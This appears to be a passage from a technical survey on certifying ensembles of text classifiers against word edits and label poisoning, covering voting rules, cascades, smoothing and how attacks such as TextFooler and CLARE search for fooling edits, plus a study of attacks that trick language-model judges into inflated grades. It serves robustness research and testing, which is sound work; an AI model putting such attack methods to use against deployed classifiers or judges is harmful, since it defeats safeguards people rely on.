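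Each rule has its own definition of robustness. Let $t$ be the correct label of a text $x$, and $S(x)$ the edit set. An ensemble is unanimity-robust on $x$ if no text in $S(x)$ makes all members predict the same wrong label. It is majority-robust if no text in $S(x)$ makes more than half of them predict the same wrong label, and averaging-robust if no text in $S(x)$ gives a wrong label the highest average score.

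The definitions of robustness for unanimity and majority rule out wrong outputs but allow rejections. If one program labels every review positive and another labels every review negative, their unanimous ensemble rejects every review because they never agree, yet it counts as robust on all of them. A spam filter might pass rejected emails to a person, and an adversary who can cause rejections could overwhelm that person with work.

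A certificate for averaging is also a certificate for unanimity. Let $Z_i(x')_c$ be the score that member $i$ gives label $c$ on an edited text $x'$. If the averaged ensemble is certified, then for every $x'$ in $S(x)$ and every wrong label $u$,

$$\sum_i Z_i(x')_t>\sum_i Z_i(x')_u.$$

If one sum exceeds another, at least one of its terms exceeds the matching term. So at least one member scores $t$ above $u$ on $x'$, and that member does not predict $u$. This holds for every wrong label, so no wrong label can get all the votes.

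The member that resists can differ from one edited text to the next. Jonas and Evans word their proof as if one member had to be robust by itself, but this does not follow. Suppose there are two labels and only two permitted edits, and each member's lead is its score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one:

| Text | Lead of model A | Lead of model B | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
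| Original | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After the first edit | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| After the second edit | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |

Neither model is robust, because each mislabels one of the edited texts. The averaged ensemble labels all three texts correctly, and the two models never both give the same text the wrong label, which no certificate for a single model could show.

A certificate that the models never all choose the same wrong label does not certify their average. If the correct label always leads by 1 in model A, but an edit makes it trail by 5 in model B, the certificate holds but the average is wrong. A certified average does not guarantee a correct majority vote either. If the correct label's leads in three models are 5, −1 and −1, the average is positive, but two of the three models are wrong.

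To certify an average, the developer can treat the ensemble as one large network whose last layer computes the mean. Interval bounds pass the box of permitted words through each member separately, so the bound on the average lead is the average of the members' separate bounds. In the table, each model's lowest lead is −1, so even exact interval bounds for each member would average to −1 and certify nothing. Bounds that keep each score as a function of the shared input, such as the linear bounds of La Malfa and colleagues, can be higher when the members are weak on different inputs.

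The members' scores must also be on comparable scales. Doubling all of a model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged but doubles its influence on the average. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) therefore normalizes each member's certified margin before choosing the weights, so a model gets more weight when its margin is large relative to its sensitivity to the input. It also notes that equal weights may not improve robustness when there are few models.

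### What the image experiments certified

Jonas and Evans tested the rules on MNIST, allowing the adversary to change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. They trained each member to be robust on only some of the digits. In the ensemble of ten, each model specialized in one digit.

| Ensemble | Rule | Certified | Errors on unaltered images | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all digits | – | 72.7% | 5.0% | – |
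| Two models | Unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Two models | Averaging | 78.1% | 3.0% | – |
| Five models | Unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Five models | Averaging | 85.3% | 1.7% | – |
| Ten models | Unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten models | Averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | – |

Using ten models instead of one gives a large gain, but five models already provide nearly all of it. Averaging certified slightly more images than unanimity in every comparison. It also gives a stronger guarantee, that the ensemble returns the correct digit. The unanimity figures come from a simple test that certifies an image if at least one member is robust on it. A developer who uses unanimity can count an image as certified if it passes either this test or the averaging certificate.

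How the members divide the possible attacks between them affects how many images can be certified. Jonas and Evans could certify only 35.6% of the images when each of two models learned to resist changes towards half of the digits, instead of changes away from half of them. An adversary may aim for any wrong digit, so neither model was trained to withstand every attack on a given image.

Counting the models individually certified on an image worked for unanimous voting but failed for majority voting. With five models, a majority certificate needs three that are robust on the same image. Jonas and Evans certified almost no images this way, because specialized models are rarely robust on the same images. The model that specialized in the digits 0 and 5 was robust on 88.0% of the images of those digits but on only 16.7% of all images, so it certified almost nothing outside its own digits. If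 the other four models certified about as many images, the five produced about 84 certificates per 100 images. Even with exactly three certificates on each covered image, these could cover only 28% of images.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, give an example in which counting certified models works. Three models are each certified on 50 of 100 inputs. If 75 inputs each have exactly two certified models, a majority vote is certified on those 75. If all three models are certified on the same 50 inputs, the vote is certified on no more inputs than each model alone. The models therefore need to be certified on different inputs, but with enough overlap that each input has a majority of certified models. Mangal and colleagues say that this balance is hard to achieve on realistic datasets.

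Their voting rule also handles several labels and unequal weights. Let $v(c,1)$ be the total weight of the members that are certified and predict label $c$, and let $U$ be the total weight of the uncertified members, whatever they predict. The vote for $y$ is certified if

$$v(y,1)>U+v(j,1)\quad\text{for every rival } j.$$

Only uncertified members can change their predicted label within the edit set, and in the worst case they all vote for the same rival label. A voting certificate that assumes this worst case is sound if the members' certificates are sound and cover the same edit set.

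### How many edits a majority survives

Many text certificates give a radius, and how the radii combine depends on what each model reads. Suppose a developer trains five models to label reviews positive or negative, and all five label a review correctly, with certified radii of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 edits. An adversary must change at least three labels to flip the majority vote. Changing the label of a model with radius $r$ takes at least $r+1$ edits, so the three models with the smallest radii require at least 2, 3 and 4 edits, respectively.

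If all five models read the whole review, the majority is certified to three edits, because the models with radii 3, 4 and 6 keep their labels. Four edits might change the majority, since the same four could change the labels of the three weakest models. With an odd number of models that all vote correctly, the majority's certified radius is the median of the members' radii.

If the models read separate sets of words and each edit affects only one model, the adversary needs 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 edits to change three models' predictions. The majority vote is therefore certified against up to 8 edits.

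The radii and the votes are the same in both cases, but when the five models share a text, the adversary can use each edit against all of them. When they read separate words, each edit affects only one model, so the adversary has to divide a fixed number of edits among them.

Many designs fall between these extremes. If one edit can reach up to $k$ members, the number of edits needed to change a chosen set of members is at least

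$$\max\left(\max_i\,(r_i+1),\ \left\lceil\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i+1)\right\rceil\right),$$

where $i$ runs over that set. The adversary must spend enough edits for the hardest member in the set, and $E$ edits can make at most $kE$ changes to what the members read. For the five models, the results are:

| Members that one edit can reach | Edits needed to change three | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|
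| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 3 |

The second row applies to substitutions when a hash of each word decides which model reads it.

In practice, giving the models separate words has a smaller advantage than the table suggests, because a model that reads a fifth of a review will usually have a smaller radius than one that reads all of it. For a shared text, the true radius of the vote may also be larger than the three edits that the models' individual radii can prove, because the four edits that change one model might not change the others. Proving a larger radius requires analysing the models together.

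### Finding the adversary's cheapest attack

With two labels and members that read separate words, the adversary needs the fewest edits when it changes the weakest members. With more labels, a member may be hard to move to the leading rival but easy to move to a third label. Suppose three models label an article "sport" and two label it "business", with ties going to "business". Moving any of the three to "business" takes four edits, but a single edit can move one of them to "world". The vote is then 2 to 2 to 1, and "business" wins. A certificate based only on direct moves to "business" would wrongly give a radius of 3.

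In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (April 2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues solve this problem for adversaries who change training labels. Their method, EnsembleCert, builds on partition aggregation, in which a changed label affects only one model. It uses the number of changes each model can withstand, rather than assuming that one change always flips a model's vote.

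Let $\rho_i^c$ be the fewest label changes that make model $i$ predict label $c$ for the given test input, with $\rho_i^c=0$ for the label it already predicts. Let $v_i^c$ be 1 if model $i$ votes for $c$ after the attack and 0 otherwise. The cheapest way for a rival $c'$ to overtake the winner $c^*$ is the solution of

$$\min_{v}\ \sum_i\sum_c \rho_i^c\,v_i^c\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\left(v_i^{c'}-v_i^{c^*}\right)\ge\mathbb{1}[c^*<c'],$$

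with exactly one vote per model. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c^*<c']$ is 1 if $c^*$ wins ties against $c'$. The developer solves this for every rival, takes the smallest answer and subtracts one.

The rival has to overtake only the original winner, not every other label. This simplification doesn't change the answer, because the prediction changes exactly when some label overtakes the original winner. The problem becomes a variant of the knapsack problem in which the adversary picks one option for each model. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two, while moving it from the winner to a third label, or from a third label to the rival, closes it by one. A standard algorithm solves this in time that grows with the square of the number of models. For the five review models, the costs are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, and the answer is again 9 − 1 = 8.

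Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that knowing how many label changes it takes to change each member's prediction helps most when there are few members. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 models withstood a median of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST, 12 models withstood 356, while 1,200 withstood only 82. A model trained on a small share of the data tends to change its prediction after a single label change, and the certificate can then only count votes. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data was more robust than the ensemble. In distinguishing the digit 1 from 7, the single model still had a certified accuracy of about 80% at a number of label changes that reduced the best ensemble's to zero. The main experiments treat networks as infinitely wide, so the certificates are exact only in that limit.

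To adapt EnsembleCert to word edits, a developer would assign words to models with a hash, then find the fewest edits to each model's own words that would make it output each label. A lower bound on this number is enough, since underestimating it can only make the certificate smaller. The Lipschitz method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues gives a separate bound for every rival label, but it counts characters and would have to count words instead. The deletion vote of Huang and colleagues gives one radius $r$, so the developer could use $r+1$ as the bound for every rival label.

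One substitution can change two groups, so if the smallest successful attack takes $C$ changes to the groups, it needs at least $C/2$ substitutions. With $C=9$, an attack needs at least five substitutions, so the certificate covers four. The simple vote count covers any number of copies of an inserted word. But if the developer relies on a model's radius, each copy uses up one edit unless the model ignores repeated words.

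The main obstacle is how little text each model receives. With 21 groups, a single edit could easily change a model's label, and EnsembleCert would then certify no more than the vote count does. EnsembleCert is more promising with three to five groups, where each model still has enough words to withstand some edits.

### Smoothing several models at once

A developer can combine several models with random masking by certifying each model's masked vote separately and taking the majority of the certified labels. Another way is to show all the models the same masked copies, combine their answers on each copy into one vote, and certify the resulting vote share. The masking bound applies to these combined votes because a copy that hides every changed word hides those words from all the models.

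Every model must receive the same masked copy of the text. If a 50-word text has one changed word and each copy leaves five words visible, the changed word is visible in 10% of the copies. If three models each received a separately masked copy, the changed word would be visible to at least one of them in about 27% of their joint votes, and the bound would be much weaker.

Suppose three models label 72%, 80% and 90% of the copies of this text correctly, and there are two labels. Leaving sampling error aside, the masking bound gives these radii:

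| How the models vote | Share of correct votes | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Each certified separately, then a majority | 72%, 80%, 90% | 3 |
| Each copy goes to one model chosen at random | 80.7% | 3 |
| Majority on each copy, errors overlap as much as possible | 71% | 2 |
| Majority on each copy, errors independent | 90.7% | 4 |
| Majority on each copy, errors never coincide | 100% | 6 |

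Combining the models on each copy can double the certified radius or reduce it below what the separate certificates give. The developer doesn't need to know in advance how the models' errors overlap, because they can estimate the ensemble's vote share directly from the sampled copies and apply the usual statistical bound to it.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, studied this approach for images, averaging the models' scores on each noisy copy. Their explanation is that averaging makes the winner's lead vary less from copy to copy. Let $\zeta$ be the correlation between two models' score variations, and $k$ the number of models. The variance of the lead, compared with that of a single model, is

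$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k}=\zeta+\frac{1-\zeta}{k}.$$

If the correlation is 0.5, averaging three models reduces the variance to 67% of a single model's and averaging ten reduces it to 55%, but adding more models can never bring it below 50%. For any correlation, three models achieve two thirds of the possible reduction and five achieve 80%, which agrees with Horváth and colleagues' finding that three to five models gave most of the benefit.

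Lower variance helps only if the average lead is positive. If the models tend to be wrong about an image, averaging makes them wrong more consistently. When they tend to be right, the gain can be substantial. On CIFAR-10, averaging ten networks that differed only in their random starting point raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648 with one training method, and from 0.708 to 0.756 with another. These radii measure the size of the change to the image, so they don't convert into a number of changed words.

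Running ten models takes ten times as much compute as running one, but using that compute on more copies for one model helps less. Extra copies only make the estimate of the vote share more precise, while extra models can raise the share. In one case that Horváth and colleagues modelled, 50 models increased the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many copies for one model increased it by 28%. They also stopped early when the first few models agreed on a copy. With ten models, stopping when the first two agreed kept 81% of the improvement and made certification about three times faster. The certificate remains sound because the decision to stop depends only on the copy.

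Averaging models works better when they are sensitive to different things, even without random noise. If the scores vary smoothly with the input, the distance at which the label can change depends on the lead divided by the length of its gradient, which measures how fast the lead can fall. Averaging two models with equal leads and equally long gradients at right angles keeps the lead the same and shortens the gradient by about 29%, which increases this distance by about 41%. If the gradients point the same way, averaging changes nothing. A large lead matters as much as diversity, because a model with little confidence lowers the average lead.

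Certificates for several models must account for sampling error, just as they do for one model. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) combined smoothing with weighted ensembles before Horváth's group did. According to Horváth and colleagues, it does not account for the confidence of the sampling, so its results describe robustness across a dataset but do not guarantee the label of any individual input. When models are certified separately, their chances of error also add up. With five models, limiting each radius to a 1% chance of being wrong keeps the total within 5%.

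### Why a cascade can be unsound

Some ensembles use certificates to choose which model's label to return. A cascade runs the models in a fixed order and returns the label of the first one that is certified on the input, or the last model's label if none is certified. Mangal and colleagues prove that the cascade's label can fail to be robust even when one of its models is certified on the input and every model's certificate is sound. Developers have treated such labels as certified.

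Suppose a cascade checks spam filter A, then filter B, and stops at the first one with a certificate. Each filter's certificate is sound for one edit. On the original email, A has no certificate and B labels it spam with a certificate, so the cascade reports "spam, certified". An adversary then changes one word. B still labels the email spam, as its certificate guarantees, but A now labels it legitimate with a certificate, so the cascade lets it through. A's certificate is sound because A also labelled the original email legitimate. The cascade's certificate fails because B's certificate covers only B's label, and the edit changed which filter the cascade used.

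Mangal and colleagues wrote an attack that looks for such inputs and ran it on cascades of image classifiers that Eric Wong and colleagues published in 2018. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33%. The attack found a harmful change for 88.71% of the images that the cascade certified and classified correctly, and accuracy fell to 11.17%. The best single model in that cascade had a sound certified accuracy of 95.54%. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on between 3% and 18% of certified images.

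The paper also claims that the cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of the best single model. Its results show this in 7 of 15 settings, all on MNIST. In the other eight, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher, although a stronger attack might lower it.

The same mistake is possible with text. A developer might run a classifier certified against synonym substitution, then one certified against deletions, and report whichever certificate succeeds. Taking the larger of two radii is safe if both are deterministic and apply to the same classifier, but unsafe if each belongs to a different model and the choice between models depends on the text.

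A cascade can still be certified under the stricter condition that all its models give the original text the same label and the last model is certified on it. If an earlier model is certified on an edited text, its certificate also covers the original, which is within the same number of edits, so the model gives both texts the same label. If no earlier model is certified on the edited text, the cascade uses the last model, whose label cannot have changed. This argument requires that whenever one text can be edited into another, the reverse edit is also allowed, which is true for edit distance but not for some synonym tables.

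### Why independent errors prove nothing

An ensemble's robustness depends on how often its members fail on the same texts, so it can't be calculated from their average success rates alone. If five models each have a certified accuracy of 80% and their failures are independent, at least three of them are certified on 94% of texts. If the failures instead coincide in groups of three as much as possible, at least three models are certified on only two thirds of the texts. The developer can avoid assuming independence by counting the certified models on each text.

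The Condorcet jury theorem gives a similar result for accuracy. If the voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The theorem describes the probability of an error, but an adversary searches for an edited text that makes a majority wrong instead of picking one at random.

A 20-word text has about 1.7 × 10^11 versions within two substitutions if the vocabulary has 30,000 words. If a majority of the models were wrong on only one in a million of these versions, an adversary could still choose from about 170,000 harmful ones, and any one of them would make a certificate false.

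Independence is also a poor description of models under attack. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied attacks that trick language models into giving good grades to other models' answers. Up to 62.6% of the attacks that worked on one open model also worked on another. Attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against the weakest model alone and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. This is a considerable improvement, but it was measured only against particular attacks. Maloyan states that the jury theorem does not by itself establish robustness, and that the weakest model does not meet the theorem's conditions.

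### Joint certificates for text

No published method appears to give a sound joint certificate for separately trained text classifiers against word edits. Jia et al., Ye et al. and Huang et al. each certify a single classifier. CluCERT combines several language models by voting, but its proof has the gaps described earlier. The joint certificates for separately trained models come from work on image classification and data poisoning.

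A developer could build a joint certificate for text from existing methods. When the text is short and the synonym table is small, they can run every model on every permitted version, as with a single classifier. For the 20-word example with two synonym substitutions, this would take about a minute with five models, and the result would be exact for any voting rule, including a cascade.

For longer texts, the simplest choice is to train several networks with interval bounds against the same synonym table and count how many are certified on each text. Networks trained the same way may be certified on mostly the same reviews, so combining them would add little to the 74.2% certified accuracy that Jia and colleagues reached with one network on IMDB. Specialization could make the networks differ, but with two labels, a network could learn to resist edits to positive reviews by favouring the positive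 label.

Letting several language models vote on each copy of a text with words masked or deleted needs no new proof, but it takes more model runs. With CERT-ED's sample sizes, an ensemble of five would need 25,000 runs per text unless it stopped early on copies where the first models agreed.

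## Attacking the voted classifier

Developers attack certified classifiers partly to see how much robustness the proof doesn't cover. For a given set of allowed edits, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack anyone has run. For example, RanMASK certifies nothing at masking rates below one half, so attacks are the only evidence about its robustness there.

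Attacks can also catch errors in the proof or the code. If a certificate involves no sampling, as with a vote over hash groups, one successful edit within the certified radius shows that the proof or the code is wrong. With sampled votes, the edit may instead have succeeded because the estimated vote share was too high by chance. To check, the tester can draw a large fresh sample of copies of the original text. If the new share is too low to support the certified radius, the first sample was unlucky. If it still supports the radius, the proof or the code is wrong.

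The tester must first check that an edit changed the true majority label, because sampling noise alone can flip a vote. Suppose an attack tries 200 edited texts, the correct label's true vote share on each is 0.60, and the classifier votes over 100 random copies of each text. The correct label gets fewer than 50 votes on any one text about 1.7% of the time, so the attack has about a 97% chance of producing at least one wrong label even though no edit changed the true majority. A second vote with several thousand fresh copies removes these false successes.

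Ordinary attack programs are poorly suited to finding errors in a proof because they look for edits that a reader would accept. A certificate that covers any word needs to be tested without restricting which words the attack can use. In the earlier example of a 50-word review, RanMASK's shortcut wrongly certified the review against one change, and replacing "love" with a hostile word reversed the vote. An attack limited to synonyms would try "adore" and probably fail.

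### How attack programs search

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes two steps that most word-substitution attacks share. They find an important position in the text, then look for the most harmful replacement there. TextFooler and Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack rank words by deleting each one in turn, while BERT-Attack masks each one instead. PWWS first finds the most harmful synonym for every word, then ranks the words by the damage that synonym does, with extra weight for words whose removal also lowers the score.

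All three then work down their lists and query the classifier with each candidate until the label changes. This search is greedy because it settles each word before moving to the next and never goes back. With 50 candidates per word, a 44-word news item needs at most about 2,200 queries.

Alzantot and colleagues used genetic search, which keeps a population of edited texts. It favours those with the lowest score for the correct label, combines pairs of them word by word and makes further random replacements. In particle-swarm search, each edited text copies words from the best version it has reached and from the best version in the whole population. These methods can find combinations of edits that a greedy search misses, but they need far more queries. Li and colleagues found both methods slow, and weak when they limited the number of queries.

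| Attack | Permitted edits | Where new words come from |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | Substitution | A dictionary of synonyms |
| TextFooler | Substitution | Nearby word vectors |
| BERT-Attack | Substitution | BERT's guesses for the position |
| Genetic search | Substitution | Nearby word vectors |
| Particle-swarm search | Substitution | Words that share units of meaning |
| DeepWordBug | Changes to letters within a word | Misspellings |
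| BAE-I | Insertion | BERT's guesses for the gap |
| CLARE | Substitution, insertion, merging two words into one | A language model's guesses |

BAE-I is the insertion-only version of Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack. CLARE also inserts words, for example changing "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened". It can also merge two words, which counts as two edits, a deletion and a substitution. A substitution certificate covers none of BAE-I's edits and only some of CLARE's.

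### Why voting blunts the search

A greedy attack needs a score that falls a little with each harmful edit, and vote shares often don't. Suppose the base classifier gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 90% on every copy of a text. One edit lowers this to 60%, and a second lowers it to 40%, which causes an error. An attack that uses the average probability keeps the first edit because the score fell, and then tries the second. An attack that uses only the vote share discards the first edit because the share is still 100%, so it never finds the pair that causes the error.

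Vote shares are close to 0 or 1 when the copies closely resemble the original, because the base classifier then gives nearly all of them the same label. Hiding or deleting more words spreads out the votes, which gives the attack more information.

Sampling makes the measured vote share noisy. With 100 copies, it moves in steps of 0.01, and at a true share of 0.80 it typically varies by about 0.04 from one vote to the next. If an edit lowers the true share from 0.80 to 0.78, more than a third of the time the measured share will not fall, and the attack may discard a useful edit.

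None of this removes a harmful edit from the edit set.

### Votes against summed scores

Li and colleagues measured the effect by attacking the same defences in two forms. In one, the classifier took a majority vote over its altered copies. In the other, it averaged the scores that the base classifier gave each label. BERT was the base classifier, and each prediction on AG News used 100 copies. These are the accuracies under TextFooler on 1,000 texts:

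| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under attack, summed scores | Under attack, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | – |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

When RanMASK hides 5% of the words, it cannot certify robustness to even one changed word. With summed scores it is barely more robust than an undefended BERT, but with voting it appears to be among the best defences. The gap between voting and summed scores shrinks from 47 points to 10 when RanMASK hides 90% of the words, as one would expect if the votes are then less often unanimous.

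Li and colleagues conclude that votes mainly make the search harder, and they recommend summed scores for evaluating defences. But some of the gap in their comparison may come from texts on which the summed and voted classifiers disagree. Since the certificate applies to the vote, a better test would guide the attack with the summed scores but count a success only when the vote changes.

They also denied defences access to the attacker's synonym table, which earlier tests had allowed. With that access, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6%, about 15 points higher than with a separate table.

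On these terms, FreeLB++ generally did better than the certified defences, although it offers no certificate. It trains BERT on word vectors shifted in the most harmful direction. Under TextFooler, its accuracy was 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB. SAFER had 39.5% on IMDB and RanMASK 22.0%, though these voted methods used only 16 copies there. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, RanMASK did better than FreeLB++, with 49.5% accuracy compared with 41.8%.

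### Setting up a fair test

The attack should target everything between the received text and the final label, including any model that refills hidden words and any rule that weights the members. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, from May 2026, does this for a safety filter that takes text and an image as input. Its attack uses many random copies of the input to estimate the smoothed classifier's probability of answering "safe", and alternately changes the image and the text to raise that estimate. It changes the text only by adding a suffix, so it would miss a more harmful edit in the middle.

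Testers need two limits on the number of edits. Li and colleagues let attacks change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, which is about 13 words in an average news item and 20 in an average review. Those limits are reasonable for comparing defences, but they are a poor test of a certificate with a radius of 2 or 3. To test the certificate, the tester should rerun the attack with the certified radius as the limit and every permitted word available.

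They also required each edited text to stay close in meaning to the original, which they judged by comparing vectors for the two whole texts. To limit computation, they allowed only 50 candidates per word, because accuracy hardly fell any further with more.

The tester can reduce the noise by reusing the same random choices throughout the search. With a deletion rate of 90%, each word survives in about 10 of 100 copies. If the attack replaces one word and the random choices stay fixed, the 90 or so copies without that word stay the same, and so do their votes if the base classifier is deterministic. Any change in the vote then comes from the edit. The choices should be tied to words rather than positions, because an insertion shifts the position of every later word. The attack may exploit quirks of those particular 100 copies, so a final vote on fresh copies should decide whether it succeeded.

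Reusing copies also saves most of the computation. A limit of 2,200 queries with 100 copies each allows up to 220,000 runs of the base classifier for one news item, but only about a tenth of these runs are on copies that have changed. Reports should give both the number of queries and the number of model runs, because the two can differ a hundredfold. TextFooler made an average of 317 queries per AG News text against the undefended BERT and 583 against RanMASK, where every query covered 100 copies.

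Finally, the tester should include transferred attacks, which are texts edited to fool a different classifier. The search for these edits doesn't use the voted classifier's scores, so voting can't hamper it. If a classifier does well against direct attacks but badly against transferred ones, the direct attacks probably missed weaknesses.

### CERT-ED and AdaptDel under attack

Huang and colleagues ran five attacks (CLARE, BAE-I, BERT-Attack, TextFooler and DeepWordBug) on CERT-ED, RanMASK and an undefended RoBERTa, using 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. For each prediction, both voted classifiers used 100 copies of the text with 90% of the words removed from each. The direct attacks had access to the confidence of the classifier they were attacking. In the transferred attacks, Huang and colleagues gave the voted classifiers texts that had already fooled the undefended RoBERTa.

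The CERT-ED paper reports that its method beat RanMASK in 38 of 50 comparisons, 20 under direct attacks and 18 under transferred ones. The paper's printed figures show 19 direct wins, so the total should probably be 37. Under direct attack, CERT-ED did better in every comparison with the two substitution attacks and with DeepWordBug, by up to 9.3 points. RanMASK did better against CLARE and BAE-I on AG News, IMDB and SpamAssassin, although its certificate doesn't cover insertions.

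The wins differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. Every CLARE attack on SatNews, a dataset for detecting satirical news, ran out of time against both voted classifiers, so CERT-ED's win there, 93.2% to 91.2%, is just the difference in clean accuracy. Two of RanMASK's wins against transferred attacks on SpamAssassin appear to depend on a single email each. The percentages fit test sets of 59 emails for CLARE and 47 for BAE-I, which were small because those attacks had rarely fooled the undefended classifier.

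The time limit also favoured RanMASK. An attack that lasted more than ten minutes counted as a failure, and CERT-ED processes queries about three times as fast as RanMASK, so attackers could try more edits against CERT-ED. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK.

*AdaptDel* repeated the five attacks in 2025 with a limit of two hours and at most 3,000 queries, on 200 texts per dataset. These are the accuracies under direct attack on IMDB in the two tests:

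| Attack | RanMASK, ten minutes | CERT-ED, ten minutes | RanMASK, two hours | CERT-ED, two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 85.5% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| BAE-I | 81.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 52.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 53.0% | 54.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 45.9% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 54.0% |

When the attacks had more time, RanMASK's lead of nearly 11 points under BAE-I disappeared, and CLARE did much more damage to both classifiers. Differences of a few points between the tests may be chance, since 200 texts leave a margin of error of about seven points either way. The drops of 14 points or more are too large to be chance, and the longer time limit is the most likely cause.

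AdaptDel did about as well as CERT-ED. On IMDB, it trailed most under TextFooler, with 48.5% accuracy to CERT-ED's 53.0%, a difference of nine texts. On SpamAssassin and LUN, both kept between 92% and 96% accuracy under every attack. *AdaptDel* doesn't claim that its adaptive deletion rate helps against particular attack programs.

The same test included FreeLB, the training method behind FreeLB++. On IMDB, FreeLB kept 73% accuracy under BAE-I and 73.5% under CLARE, more than any voted classifier, but only 10% under TextFooler and 6% under BERT-Attack. RanMASK kept 43% under TextFooler, whereas in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, FreeLB had beaten it under the same attack on IMDB, by 29.4% to 22.0%. The two tests used different base classifiers and limits on edits, which could explain the reversal. The 2021 benchmark also used summed scores, and the reversal would be expected if the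 newer test instead used vote shares, as the definition of a smoothed classifier implies.

Neither paper describes limiting the attacks to each text's certified radius, so the results measure how well the classifiers resist common attacks, not whether the certificates are correct.

Most texts that fooled the undefended RoBERTa did not fool the voted classifiers. On the AG News texts where TextFooler had succeeded against RoBERTa, CERT-ED correctly classified 94.2% of the originals and 89.7% of the edited versions. When TextFooler attacked CERT-ED directly, on a different selection of texts, accuracy fell to 56.1%. The transferred attacks were therefore much weaker than the direct ones on this dataset, and they gave no sign that voting had caused the direct search to miss a weakness.

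### Attacks that carry over from one member to another

When a classifier votes over copies of a text with words masked or deleted, most copies leave out any single edit. Separately trained models that vote on the full text all receive the edit, so the attack's success depends on how often a text that fools one model also fools the others.

Maloyan reports that attacks carried over between two language models up to 62.6% of the time, which suggests that this can happen often. Suppose three classifiers choose between two labels, and texts written to fool the first also fool each of the others 62.6% of the time. The majority is wrong whenever at least one of the others is also fooled, so the vote fails on at least 62.6% of these texts. If the second and third classifiers are fooled independently, it fails on 86%. An ensemble that gave a wrong label only when all three classifiers agreed on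 it would fail on at most 62.6%. Maloyan's models were grading answers, so the rate for text classifiers may be quite different.

A tester can measure how well attacks transfer between members by attacking each member in turn and recording how many of the successful texts also fool each of the others and the final vote. These figures give only a lower bound on the ensemble's vulnerability, because an adversary can also attack all the members at once. Attacks on single members may miss a text that fools two of three members if it is not the strongest attack on either.

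Members can also influence one another through the way the ensemble combines them. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, describe a detector for hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. A language model paraphrases each post several times, and several classifiers score the original and every paraphrase. A small neural network then weights the scores, starting from how much they vary across classifiers and across paraphrases. Chai and colleagues train the classifiers and the weighting network alternately on texts that simulated attackers have edited.

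They also prove a lower bound on the probability of detecting a harmful post, and the bound rises with the number of rewrites. This is weaker than a robustness certificate because the proof assumes that the rewrites keep the post's meaning and that the classifiers generally label varied texts correctly, and an adversary can look for a post that breaks either assumption. The classifiers' weights also depend on the text, so an edit that fools two classifiers might also increase their weight. An attack on the whole detector could find this effect, which an attack on the classifiers alone would miss.

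## Reporting certified accuracy beside attack success

An attack can reveal that a classifier fails on a text, and a certificate can prove that it doesn't. For many test texts neither happens, so one figure alone tells the reader little. The quantity of interest is the true robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly in every version the adversary may produce. Let $S_r(x)$ be the set of texts within $r$ permitted edits of $x$, including $x$ itself. For $N$ test texts $x_j$ with correct labels $y_j$, the true robust accuracy is

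$$\text{Rob}(r)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x')=y_j\ \text{for every}\ x'\in S_r(x_j)\big].$$

A sound certificate limits it from below and any attack limits it from above:

$$\text{certified accuracy}(r)\ \le\ \text{Rob}(r)\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}(r).$$

The proof works one text at a time. If the classifier labels a text $x$ correctly and the certificate covers $r$ edits, every version in $S_r(x)$ gets the correct label, so $x$ counts towards the true robust accuracy. Whenever every version in $S_r(x)$ gets the correct label, the version the attack returns does too, so the attack fails.

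All three figures must refer to the same classifier, edit set, radius and test texts. If the attack uses synonyms outside the certificate's table, or changes more words than the radius covers, accuracy under attack can fall below certified accuracy even though the proof is correct. If the attack has fewer options than the certificate allows, the inequality still holds but the upper limit is looser. Certifying one random sample of 1,000 texts and attacking another can also reverse the order, because each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

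### One thousand texts at three edits

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 texts against an adversary who may make three edits. The classifier labels 900 texts correctly before the attack and 760 after it, and the certificate covers 520 of the 900.

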